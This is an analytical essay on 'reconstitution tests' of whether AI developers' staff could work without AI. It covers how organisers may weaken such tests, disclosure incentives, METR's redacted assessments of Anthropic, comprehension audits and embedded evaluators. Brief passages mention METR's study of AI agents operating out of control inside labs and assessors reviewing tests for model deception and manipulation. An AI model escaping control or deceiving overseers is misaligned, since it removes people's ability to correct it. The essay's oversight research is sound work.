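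Frequent light tests can be better than rare thorough ones. Suppose an annual test has a 90% chance of revealing that staff have lost an important skill. If they lose it just after the test, nobody will find out for a year. A monthly check with only a 30% chance of revealing the loss would have an 88% chance of doing so within six months, if the checks were independent. But frequent checks help only if each one can reveal the problem. An exercise on eight chips will not show that staff can no longer find a slow chip among 25,000, however often they repeat it.

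The deeper checks are meant to cover such blind spots, but the framework contains no timetable for them. The Safety Advisory Group can ask for a deeper check when it wants more evidence. If a model's automated scores stay below the warning level, the group may decide that no further action is needed. A blind spot in the automated tests could therefore prevent the check that would have revealed it. OpenAI could avoid this by running deeper checks on some models that pass the automated tests easily.

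Obsolete also cites a Financial Times report from April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the company's practices were still "really rigorous" and that such descriptions were not "very fair". Shorter testing is not necessarily worse, because automation can turn weeks of work into hours without losing anything. One can therefore learn little from the length of a test without also knowing what the testers stopped doing. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also commits the company to keep publishing its findings with each frontier release, which gives outsiders something to compare.

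Demanding tests can also be inconclusive. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk of its models helping to make weapons was low. More than nine months later, after considerable work that included a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He wants companies to seek the "most risk reduction we can get per unit of business pain". He warns that when staff consider a requirement unreasonable, they may work hard to comply with its wording but neglect its purpose. An overambitious reconstitution test could lead staff to stage the test for the same reason.

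Karnofsky also gives an example of a company keeping a demanding commitment despite commercial pressure. Anthropic had publicly committed to making its models resist attempts to extract help with chemical and biological weapons. This required work from many teams with other priorities, and the safeguards sometimes annoyed customers by blocking harmless requests. He believes the company would not have reached the same level of protection without the commitment. He was closely involved in the work, so he is not a neutral judge, but the example counts against the view that competition weakens every demanding safety measure.

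The argument for scalable methods is weaker for reconstitution tests, which check whether people can work without AI, than for model evaluations. A developer can run thousands of automated tests on a model overnight, but a reconstitution test takes up the participants' working hours, and nobody can speed it up by letting AI do part of the work.

### Telling streamlining from drift

A company that improves its methods and one that quietly drops the difficult part may publish very similar explanations. More evidence about the changes at OpenAI and Anthropic could help distinguish between these two cases.

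| Change | Evidence of sensible streamlining | Evidence of drift |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI turns from drills to continuous red-teaming | Some red-team exercises surprise managers and engineers and test their response | Red-teamers test only the models' safeguards |
| Anthropic doubles the interval between evaluations | The next evaluations include the techniques that were missing | The evaluations stay the same and still run late |
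| Anthropic drops readiness exercises from its policy | Dated records show that the exercises continued under another plan | Nobody has run one since the rewrite |
| Anthropic relies partly on a staff survey | The company checks the answers against records of actual work | The survey becomes the usual evidence |

On the public record, the longer interval looks most like streamlining, because Anthropic named specific defects and explained how more time would help correct them. The missing readiness exercises are more worrying, because the changelog gives no reason for dropping them. OpenAI's decision on drills falls between these two cases. The company disclosed the change and gave a reason, but the replacement it named does not obviously test the same thing.

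The most direct evidence would come from running the old and new methods side by side at least once. If Larkfield wanted to replace a two-week rebuild with a set of two-day exercises, it could do both in the same quarter, with different teams, and compare the faults they found. If the rebuild found nothing that the short exercises had missed, the company would have a reasonable case for running it less often. Doing both would take more time in the first year, which a company in a hurry would be especially reluctant to give.

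A delayed release gives an easier way to check why a test was shortened. If the organisers cut days only because they were busy, they should be willing to restore them when the launch slips by a month. If they don't, lack of time was probably not their only reason.

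## The cost of failing, and what a partial pass shows

Organisers may also shorten a reconstitution test because they fear the result. A developer that designs, grades and publishes its own test decides how hard to make it and faces the consequences if its staff fail, so it has a reason to stage the test even when it can spare the chips and time for a full one.

### What a recorded failure could cost

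Failing the test could delay a release, because directors may hesitate to launch a model that deepens the company's reliance on AI just after learning that staff can't manage without it. A regulator who saw the result could ask why the company lets AI write code that its own engineers can't repair.

Lawsuits from investors are a newer risk. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after a record stock offering that raised $81 billion, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If a listed developer had failed a test but told investors that its staff could carry on without AI, shareholders could use the test record against it in court. A company that had never run the test would have no such record. Publishing a partial pass carries some legal risk too, because a true statement can mislead investors if it leaves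 out an important fact. A cautious lawyer might advise the company to run few tests and disclose little about them.

Investors don't always punish caution. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. One morning's price is weak evidence, especially as unconfirmed rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented the delay as the company's own choice, not a response to an incident. A failed test would be different because it would reveal that managers lacked a safeguard they had expected to have.

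One consequence of failing is that the manager who ran the test has to explain the result to colleagues, while the whole company benefits from what the test revealed. Karnofsky has described feeling pressure to declare that Anthropic's models had not crossed certain lines, which suggests that even people who care about safety feel this conflict.

### Ways to raise the pass rate

Larkfield, the imaginary developer, could make a pass more likely without removing any component from the plan. The table uses invented figures for one difficult task, finding and fixing a fault in a large training run.

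| Choice | Demanding version | Chance of a pass | Easier version | Chance of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | None; 30% of engineers can do the task today | 30% | One month, in which another 50% can relearn it | 80% |
| Team | 60 people drawn at random from 1,000, of whom only five can do the task | 27% | Organisers include one of the five | Nearly 100% |
| Hints | The fault has 16 equally likely causes, and the team has time to check four | 25% | Organisers mention the network, which leaves five causes | 80% |
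| Pass mark | A score of 80, when teams average 70 and typically vary by 10 | 16% | A score of 60 | 84% |
| Attempts | One, with a 30% chance of success | 30% | Three, of which Larkfield reports the best | 66% |

Each of these choices can be reasonable. A company that plans to retire a model will have some notice, and in an emergency it would call its best engineers first. The pass mark has to allow some tolerance when nobody knows how fast unaided work should go. The choices become a problem when Larkfield makes them in order to pass, or when readers of the result don't know about them.

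Advance notice can also let AI help with a test that is meant to be done without it. If Larkfield announces the date a month ahead, engineers can have their agents write a guide to every likely fault, then print the guide and follow it on the day. The Y-12 guards who watched simulations of the next day's attacks had a similar advantage. Larkfield could ban such guides, but its engineers could still use what they remembered from them.

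A pass can hide how close a result was to the threshold. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). In the private version, the company put its central estimate of the speed-up just below a factor of two and said that it might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have given readers a better idea. In Anthropic's defence, it thought its own estimate was more likely too high than too low, but many readers would have imagined a figure well below two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they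 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Deciding which components to test

A simple rule can illustrate how the fear of failing affects the scope of a test. No developer is known to use it. Suppose Larkfield includes a component only if

*V* > *C* + *f* × *L*

where *V* is the value to the company of learning whether staff can manage the component, *C* is the cost of testing it, *f* is the chance that they fail, and *L* is the cost of a recorded failure. The next table assumes that *L* is $40 million. The other figures are invented too.

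| Component | Year | *V* | *C* | *f* | *C* + *f* × *L* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | 1 | $5 million | $0.5 million | 5% | $2.5 million | Include |
| Large training run | 1 | $20 million | $6 million | 20% | $14 million | Include |
| Data preparation | 3 | $5 million | $0.7 million | 10% | $4.7 million | Include |
| Large training run | 3 | $20 million | $10 million | 50% | $30 million | Leave out |

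Growing reliance on AI raises both *C* and *f*. Staff who are out of practice take longer over repairs, which increases spending on chips, and they are more likely to fail altogether. Both numbers also rise for data preparation, but much less than for the large run, where AI had taken over more of the difficult work. Developers therefore drop the large run, the hardest component, from the test first.

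In the third year, the large run is still worth its direct cost, since Larkfield would pay $10 million to learn something worth $20 million. The organisers drop it because the risk of a recorded failure adds an expected cost of $20 million. They would keep it if a failure cost less than $20 million instead of $40 million.

The more a company relies on AI, the more it needs to know whether it could cope without it, so *V* should rise too. Larkfield would keep the large run if *V* grew from $20 million to more than $30 million by the third year. That could happen at a company whose directors took the danger seriously. But failing would embarrass the company immediately, while much of the test's benefit would come only in an emergency that might be years away, and some of it would go to the public rather than the company.

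*V* can even fall as staff lose skill, because organisers who are already 95% sure that the team would fail would learn little from the test. That is an honest reason to skip it and save the money, provided they record that they expected a failure. Outsiders who don't know what the organisers know could still learn a lot from the test.

If the rule is right, private tests should also include more of the difficult components than published ones, because *L* is small when nobody outside the company will see the result. Someone with access to a developer's records could check this. If private tests omit the same components as published ones, cost or lack of time would be a better explanation than fear of failing.

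### How much a pass should change anyone's mind

Suppose a rebuild has eight components. Staff have a 95% chance of managing each of the first seven and a 30% chance of managing the eighth. If the results are independent, staff would pass a test of the seven easier components about 70% of the time (0.95⁷), but would complete a full rebuild only about 21% of the time (0.95⁷ × 0.3). Larkfield can therefore more than triple its pass rate by leaving the eighth component out of the test.

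The results probably wouldn't be independent, because the same people and tools affect several components. In the extreme case, results depend only on the team's general skill, and any team that can manage a harder component can also manage all the easier ones. The partial test would then pass 95% of the time and the full rebuild would succeed 30% of the time, so the gap would be even wider. Success on one component could also make failure on others more likely. If Larkfield has only a few strong engineers and assigns them to one component, the others suffer and both rates fall.

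A full rebuild can't succeed more often than its hardest component, which here succeeds 30% of the time, however strongly the components' results are correlated. Passing the seven easier components is also weak evidence that staff can manage the eighth. The chance that they can stays at 30% if the results are independent and rises only to 32% if general skill determines every result.

A reader of the test report usually wants to know whether the staff can rebuild the system. Under Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the reader's odds that they can by the ratio of the chance of a pass if they can to the chance of a pass if they can't. If the reader starts from even odds, the odds after a pass equal that ratio.

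| Test | Pass if able | Pass if not able | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier components only | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| Hardest component only | 80% | 10% | 89% | 18% |
| Hardest component, with hints | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |

A pass on the easier components raises the reader's confidence only from 50% to 53%, which is hardly worth reporting. About 18 such passes in a row would match one pass on the hardest component, but only if each were independent evidence. Repeated tests that omit the hardest component aren't independent, because staff who can't manage that component can keep passing them.

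A narrow test of the hardest component can therefore be better than a broad test of the other seven, even though the broad test looks far more thorough. It may also take less work to set up. But its value depends on the organisers guessing correctly which component is hardest. It would also miss faults that arise between components, like the one that spoiled Starliner's first flight after Boeing had tested the parts separately.

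The most informative test is also the one managers have most reason to avoid. At even odds, staff fail the test of the easier components 15% of the time and the test of the hardest component 55% of the time. Hints reduce the failure rate on the hardest component to about 22%. Larkfield could then truthfully report that it had tested the hardest component, but a pass would be much weaker evidence that staff can work without AI.

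### Why silence should be bad news

Economists have an argument that seems to solve this problem. If readers assume a company hides only bad results, any company with a better result will want to publish it.

Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) explains the idea with boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds up to 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted the apples inside. The seller may leave the box unlabelled but may not lie. A sensible buyer who sees no label concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have said "at least three". For the same reason, the buyer takes "at least six" to mean exactly six, so the seller might as well state the true number. Grossman shows that this holds even for a monopolist, who has no competitor to expose a poor product.

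To apply the argument to a reconstitution test, suppose everyone knows that the test covers eight components and that each developer has tested its staff on all of them. A developer whose staff managed all eight will say so. Readers then know that silence means seven or fewer, so a developer whose staff managed seven also reports its result, to avoid being taken for one that did worse. The same reasoning applies to six, five and so on, until only a developer whose staff managed none has no reason to report.

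Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches a similar result for a salesman who knows several facts about a product and may withhold any of them but not misstate them. If telling the buyer costs nothing and the buyer can detect any withholding, the buyer assumes the worst about whatever is missing, so the salesman does best to reveal everything.

Reconstitution tests don't meet these conditions. Readers generally can't tell what a developer has left out. If a developer reports that its staff completed all six components, that sounds like a perfect score to readers who don't know there were eight. Epoch AI's list of tasks would help readers notice a missing phase, but it wouldn't help them notice that the organisers had replaced a large training run with a small one or dropped an engineer who was likely to fail.

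Readers also can't tell whether a silent developer got a bad result or never ran the test. Suppose half of all developers have never run one, and the rest have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. If readers assume that untested developers would average 50, they will estimate every silent developer's score at about 41, the average across untested developers and those withholding low scores. Developers that score below about 41 therefore do best to say nothing. A developer that expects a low score loses little by testing privately first and publishing only if the result is good.

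When outsiders know about a test, they can notice a developer's refusal to take it and ask for the reason. For example, Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. That refusal alone doesn't show that the company expected a bad result. Nobody expects to see a reconstitution test, so a developer that keeps one private attracts no such questions.

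Checking a claim can be difficult too. Grossman limits this part of his argument to statements a buyer can verify cheaply, such as the weight of a diamond. He excludes a doctor's claim to be the world's best ulcer doctor, because it isn't clear what "best" means. "Our staff could rebuild our systems without AI" is more like the doctor's claim than the diamond's weight.

For qualities that are hard to verify, Grossman suggests that sellers can offer a warranty against something buyers will notice, such as a car breaking down. A developer could promise its customers a refund if it ever lost its AI and failed to restore its service within a month. But if such a loss happened once in a hundred years on average, even a company certain to miss that deadline would expect a $500 million promise to cost only $5 million a year, and it might well make the promise for the publicity.

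### Choosing a test in order to persuade

Even if a developer had to describe its test honestly and publish the result whatever happened, it could still choose a test that favours it. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyses this situation with a prosecutor who decides how to investigate a defendant and must report the outcome truthfully to a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if the chance of guilt is at least 50%.

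A perfect investigation would lead to a conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor can get more convictions with a less accurate investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. The evidence then points to guilt in 60% of cases. Half of those defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge therefore convicts twice as many people as are guilty, even though he knows how the investigation works.

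Larkfield could do the same with a regulator that thinks there is a 30% chance that Larkfield's staff can work without AI, and that will approve a release once it thinks the chance is at least 50%. Larkfield's best test is one that able staff always pass and other staff pass 43% of the time. It then gets approval 60% of the time.

But the test can't be very easy. With the same 30% starting point, a pass on the easier components alone would raise the regulator's belief only to 33%, so the release would not go ahead. If the regulator demanded 80% confidence instead of 50%, Larkfield would have to choose a test that unable staff passed no more than 11% of the time. A demanding reader can therefore force a developer to run a better test, but only if the reader knows how the organisers chose the team, what hints they gave and how many attempts they allowed. If Larkfield can hide these things,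 it can present an easy test as a strict one.

### The redactions in METR's assessment

METR's outside assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 shows how limited disclosure works in practice. METR was measuring how much AI speeds up the company's research, but a test of whether staff could manage without AI would use some of the same confidential information.

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR internal data and interviews with staff over about 11 weeks. METR takes no payment for such work, though the companies it evaluates give it free use of their models. Brinsa explains that METR controlled its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could decline individual requests for information. Anthropic could also redact anything that wasn't already public, but METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic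 had made redactions and whether any findings depended heavily on them.

METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did so to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. For example, METR found no bottleneck that might stop research from speeding up further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary to get the report at all.

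Milgrom's argument implies that readers should assume the worst about evidence they know a company has withheld. Here the worst would be that research is speeding up even more than the public evidence suggests, and Mowshowitz thinks METR is hinting at a stronger case than it could publish. But the argument assumes that disclosure doesn't harm the company, and Anthropic says disclosure would help its competitors. That is believable, because details of how a company speeds up its research would be very useful to others trying to do the same.

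When disclosure has a drawback, developers hide some good results along with the bad ones. Suppose again that scores run evenly from 0 to 100, that every developer has tested its staff, and that publishing sets a developer back by the equivalent of 20 points. Only those with scores above 40 will publish. Readers will assume that the rest average 20, which underrates a developer that scored 39 and overrates one that scored 2. A developer that kept its reconstitution test secret could give the same reason as Anthropic, since a full report would describe how it trains its models and where those models tend to fail.

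An earlier exercise supports the view that companies redact to protect commercially valuable information, not only to avoid embarrassment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the danger of AI agents operating out of control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from cases noted in the report, the companies redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions. A finding that agents might escape control is embarrassing, but it wouldn't help a competitor train a better model.

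A report without redactions can still leave a great deal out. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it had no specific redactions to comment on, but the report relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not made public, including internal evaluations and monitoring. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to exclude that evidence. A component missing from a reconstitution test would be just as hard to notice, because the report would contain no redaction to mark the missing result.

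The dispute over the November redactions has since reached the British Parliament. On 4 December, Anthropic refused to give a House of Commons committee the unredacted report (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). White, who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off the company continues to assess.

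The committee's chair replied the same day in a letter also titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). He wrote that this reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition before public safety, and he asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Anthropic's response could help outsiders tell whether it is withholding the evidence only because of competitors or also for other reasons. A company worried only about competitors should be more willing to show the evidence to a committee in confidence than to publish it, as long as it trusts the committee to prevent leaks. If Anthropic refuses this request too, competition will be a less complete explanation for its silence.

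## What would keep the hardest components in

A developer that picks the components, the team and the grader for its own test can avoid finding out what its staff can't do. Most of the possible countermeasures give at least one of those choices to someone else. The most detailed version is Bodkin and colleagues' comprehension audit, whose rules on selection, notice and failure would also suit a reconstitution test.

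### How a comprehension audit works

An audit examines one "contribution", a piece of research or engineering for which a person or team is accountable. This might be a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to the training recipe, and may consist of hundreds of code changes or agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the result is accountable for all of it, no matter how much of it AI did.

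Ideally, outside auditors work inside the company for months. They first learn its systems, as a new engineer would, and then follow code changes, experiments and upcoming releases. They decide what to audit, within a limit on the number of audits. They can choose work because it is important, because people seem to have reviewed it poorly, or at random. While they study the code and records, they don't tell the people responsible for the work that they are auditing it.

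If the auditors decide to go ahead, they give notice too short for the team to learn what it should already know. The company proposes who will attend, but the auditors compare the names with the project's history. They can summon others and disregard anyone who didn't work on the project. If the team doesn't meet the auditors in time, the work goes on hold until it does.

The meeting resembles a thesis defence and lasts perhaps 90 minutes. Contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display files but not to analyse them or compose answers, and they must disclose anything they learned only after finishing the work. The auditors expect them to understand the design, the code and the process thoroughly and to know the results well. They don't expect explanations of a model's inner workings that nobody in the industry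 could give. Someone on the team must be able to answer questions about each important aspect, but no one person has to know everything.

The grade is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure, and a single critical gap results in a failure. After a failure, the company must hold back every system that depends on the contribution, including systems for internal use, until auditors confirm that the team has closed the gap. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything, and the company must roll back the affected releases. Teams can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. The board should rely mainly on the record of the first meeting, because a second one would give the team more time to prepare.

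All of these penalties fall on the organisation. Managers may not discipline contributors or mark them down in performance reviews because of a failed audit.

The audit mainly addresses reliance on AI. Staff who might have to explain any piece of work have a reason to read it before approving it. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automated advice. That supports the general idea, but the experiment didn't involve AI researchers or anything like today's volume of code.

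### What random audits can find

If a share *f* of all contributions would fail, the chance that *n* randomly chosen audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For example, if a quarter would fail, 17 audits have a more than 99% chance of finding a failure, since 0.75¹⁷ is less than 1%. Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many audits other cases need.

| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For 90% | For 99% |
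|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that auditors recognise each one they meet. If auditors overlooked half the failures, they would still find at least one failure across 17 audits about 90% of the time.

A clean result is less informative than readers might assume from the 99% figure. Even if Larkfield passes all 17 audits, up to 16% of its work could still fail, at the usual 95% confidence level. The gaps in understanding might also be concentrated in one area, such as the software that keeps the large cluster running.

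Excluding the hardest work from an audit does more damage than auditing fewer contributions. Suppose Larkfield produces 100 contributions in a quarter, 25 of which would fail an audit. The large cluster accounts for 25 of the contributions and 20 of the failures. Managers persuade the auditors to leave the cluster team alone because it is busy with a release. Seventeen audits of the remaining work would still find a failure about 73% of the time, but they would typically find one instead of four. Larkfield's results would look much better even though its staff had learned nothing new.

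Bodkin and colleagues propose a way to keep the hardest components from being left out. Auditors must carry out some audits that are chosen at random or spread deliberately across all units. They can drop other planned audits after studying the work, but must explain why in a "screening report". The review board then tracks how often auditors drop audits and which parts of the company they rarely visit. This could reveal whether the audits are weakening, a check that few safety proposals include.

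### Competition, cramming and the missing trial

Bodkin and colleagues expect developers to try to weaken the audits to keep up in the race. They rely on independent auditors and published results to resist this, and argue that managers have their own reasons to keep understanding their systems. They also note that Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit outside evaluators, which suggests that competition can also improve safety. They think the strongest protection would be an outside mandate that binds all the competing companies.

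They are right about the mandate, but their other arguments depend on companies that can still refuse. As they acknowledge, there are few leading developers and few organisations able to audit them, and most of these auditors rely on the developers' voluntary cooperation. An auditor that halts a major release might therefore not be invited back.

Cramming is a smaller problem. The short notice leaves little time for it, and auditors can depart from their agenda to probe a rehearsed answer or fail a team they suspect of cheating. Contributors also have less reason to cheat because nobody loses pay or standing over a failed audit. Memorising an AI-written summary the night before is harmful, but reading AI-written code all year in case of an audit would be welcome because the engineer learns the code.

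No frontier developer has tried the audits. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot of at least 22 audits, with two full-time auditors. They estimate it would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting time spent setting up access and training the auditors. Two auditors would grade each meeting separately and should agree at least 90% of the time. If the auditors found almost no gaps in knowledge, the pilot couldn't show whether staff understood their work well or the audits were poor at detecting ignorance.

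The pilot would not restrict development or releases, which is a sensible way to start because the grading rules are immature and a mistaken failing grade could be expensive. But the power to halt a release is the audit's hardest component, and the one a company in a hurry would most want to remove. If the pilot became permanent, the audit would lack that power.

A successful audit programme could also displace reconstitution tests. A two-week rebuild by sixty people would take 4,800 hours, 32 times the staff time of the pilot, and would also need chips. A manager could reasonably ask why the company should pay for both. One reason is that an engineer who can explain every line of the recovery software may still be too slow at restoring a failed cluster. The audits also follow current work, so they could easily miss a scheduler that AI wrote two years ago and nobody has changed since, even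 though a rebuild would depend on it.

Audits could still improve reconstitution tests. A team that can't explain its part of the system will probably struggle to rebuild it, so audit results would help identify the hardest component before a test.

### Drawing the components of a rebuild

The same ideas can protect a reconstitution test. An outsider could draw the component at random, which would stop organisers from quietly avoiding the one they fear. But a random draw alone may take a long time to reach the hardest component. If Larkfield tests one of eight components each quarter, with equal chances each time, there is a 59% chance that a whole year passes without a test of the hardest one, so Larkfield needs a further rule.

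| Rule for quarterly tests | Chance that a year passes without the hardest component | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chances for all eight | 59% | Too slow |
| The hardest component once a year, in a randomly chosen quarter | None | If it hasn't come up by the third test, everyone knows the fourth will cover it |
| A 50% chance for the hardest component every quarter | 6% | An unlucky run of draws can still leave it out |

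Combining random selection with a limit on how long a component can be left out would work best. The hardest component could have an even chance of being included each quarter and become compulsory after, say, five tests in a row without it. That would happen only about 3% of the time, so staff would almost never be able to predict when the component would be included.

In the simple model of drift described at the start, 80% of tests eventually lacked the hardest component. A rule that raised the chance of restoring it from 5% to 50% would cut that share to 29%, even if organisers were just as keen to drop it.

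Someone still has to decide which component is hardest, and the planners have an interest in the answer. The outsider could ask staff in confidence, look at earlier failures, and check where people rely most on agents. The compulsory component should change when the hardest one does, for example if data preparation becomes harder than the large run because AI has taken it over.

The list of components matters as much as the draw. If Larkfield splits data preparation into six small items, the list grows from eight items to thirteen, and the chance that an equal draw picks the large run falls from one in eight to one in thirteen. The outsider should therefore keep the list. Epoch AI's published list of tasks would be a good starting point because no developer can rewrite it before a test.

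A surprise test is hard to arrange when a component needs 25,000 chips, because many people will notice the reservation. Larkfield could reserve the same chips for three days every quarter and announce the component only that morning. If the component drawn needed few chips, researchers could have the rest back at once. This would cause some disruption four times a year, but staff could no longer tell from the reservation which component would be tested. The outsider would also have to keep the scenario secret, unlike the officials who emailed the 2012 knowledge test to Y-12's contractor.

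### Exclusions with an end date

Some exclusions are unavoidable. Testing a component might endanger a service that customers are using, or the necessary chips might be in use for an urgent safety repair. Larkfield should then be able to leave the component out, as long as it publishes the exclusion, the reason and the date by which it will test the component.

Readers cannot otherwise see what a test leaves out. A fixed list of components and published exclusions would show them every gap, and Larkfield would have to expect questions about each one.

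Published exclusions can become routine. If the same sentence about operational risk appears under "large training run" four years in a row, the company has been honest but still hasn't tested the component. Giving each exclusion an end date helps because readers can see when it has passed. The outsider could also refuse to accept the same reason for a second postponement, so that Larkfield would have to remove the obstacle instead of describing it again. A company that can't test its recovery software without endangering customers may need a separate cluster, which TSB lacked for its performance tests.

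### Repair before punishment

How severe the consequences of a failed test should be depends on who decides what the test covers. Mild consequences may leave the problem unfixed, while severe ones give organisers a reason to avoid failing.

In the earlier example, an expected penalty of $20 million led the organisers to drop the large run in the third year. A rule that halted releases after a failure would have raised the penalty and given them a stronger reason to drop the run.

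If an outsider chooses the component, Larkfield can no longer avoid the penalty by leaving that component out of the test, but it can make the penalty less likely by training its staff. Practice that halved their chance of failing would save $10 million per test on average, so Larkfield would gain by spending anything less than that on practice. Developers should therefore give up control over the scope before they attach serious penalties to the result. If the penalties came first, they would probably speed up the drift toward partial tests.

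Even then, repair should come first. After a first failure, Larkfield could publish the finding, name a manager and a deadline, and have a different team repeat the component. It would halt dependent releases only if it missed the deadline or if the failure itself was dangerous. This is closer to a conditional pass in a comprehension audit than to an outright failure. Google did not reprimand staff in its disaster tests, which supports the gentler approach to individuals.

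The deadline is the weak point, because a company could extend it repeatedly or coach one team on one fault until the team passed. Using a new team and a new fault would prevent the coaching, and publishing the number of extensions would at least make the delays visible. Larkfield might also pressure the grader, which would be harder for outsiders to detect than a missing component.

### Evaluators inside the companies

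All of these rules need an outsider with enough access to apply them. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving a team of outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, without waiting for its competitors to do the same (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The evaluators would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that some bank regulators place inside banks.

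A team from METR started to receive this access within weeks, by mid-October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that the team has six members, who have company laptops, office space and roughly the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk assessors use. Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

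These terms are considerably better than those for METR's November assessment, when Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR's evaluators could learn from a conversation in the office that a component was no longer in a test plan, which no reader of a published report could do. But the exception for architecture might cover part of any report on a rebuild. Access also doesn't settle every question. METR writes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted in November had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it.

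OpenAI quickly promised to match Anthropic's commitment but then offered less. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, made the promise on 12 September, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Nine weeks later, OpenAI announced a pilot with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The access appears much more restrictive than Altman had promised, according to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on site to review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

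Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and the choice of partners, but sees an apparent retreat. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling a later, weaker agreement with the White House and didn't mention Altman's promise. He hopes the pilot will lead to full access, and OpenAI does call it a first phase. Still, the apparent retreat is the closest thing so far to the predicted drift, and it happened before the first assessment began. A six-week visit would also be of little use against drift in a reconstitution test, because an evaluator has to see at least two successive tests to notice that the second is easier.

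*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's published principles for assessors include giving a company time to fix findings before publication. This is standard practice for security holes and protects users. But if staff failed a reconstitution test, practised for a month and passed before the report came out, the delay could hide the first failure, which is the most important result. An assessor can avoid this by publishing both results.

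What such evaluators should see and how they should report are still unsettled, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). There is also no agreed way to pay them. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting company that will evaluate Anthropic's models, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. That could ease the shortage of qualified auditors, but it also means that an evaluator may have a lot to lose if its relationship with the developer breaks down.

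Miles Brundage and co-authors have proposed a standard for how much access auditors get. As Bodkin and colleagues summarise it, the standard has four levels, from AAL-1 (limited assurance) to AAL-4 (very high assurance). From AAL-2 upwards, outside auditors have deep access for at least several months, examine how a company manages safety, security and risk, and can interview staff about how things work in practice. Bodkin and colleagues consider this the broadest audit anyone had proposed, though it doesn't include testing what the staff understand. An AAL-2 auditor would have enough time and access to supervise a reconstitution test, but could reach that level of assurance without asking for one.

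A company might earn a high level for its security and governance, and readers might wrongly assume that the level also covers its ability to work without AI. The auditor would need to state separately whether staff had taken a test of working without AI.

### Metrics that point to the hardest component

An outsider who has to identify the hardest component needs evidence of where people have stopped doing the work. Chan and colleagues have fourteen metrics that could supply some of it. They are interested in "oversight capacity", which includes the expertise to understand the research process and the people and tools needed to control it. They suggest that companies start by recording how researchers spend their time, which important decisions involve AI, and what AI systems have permission to do.

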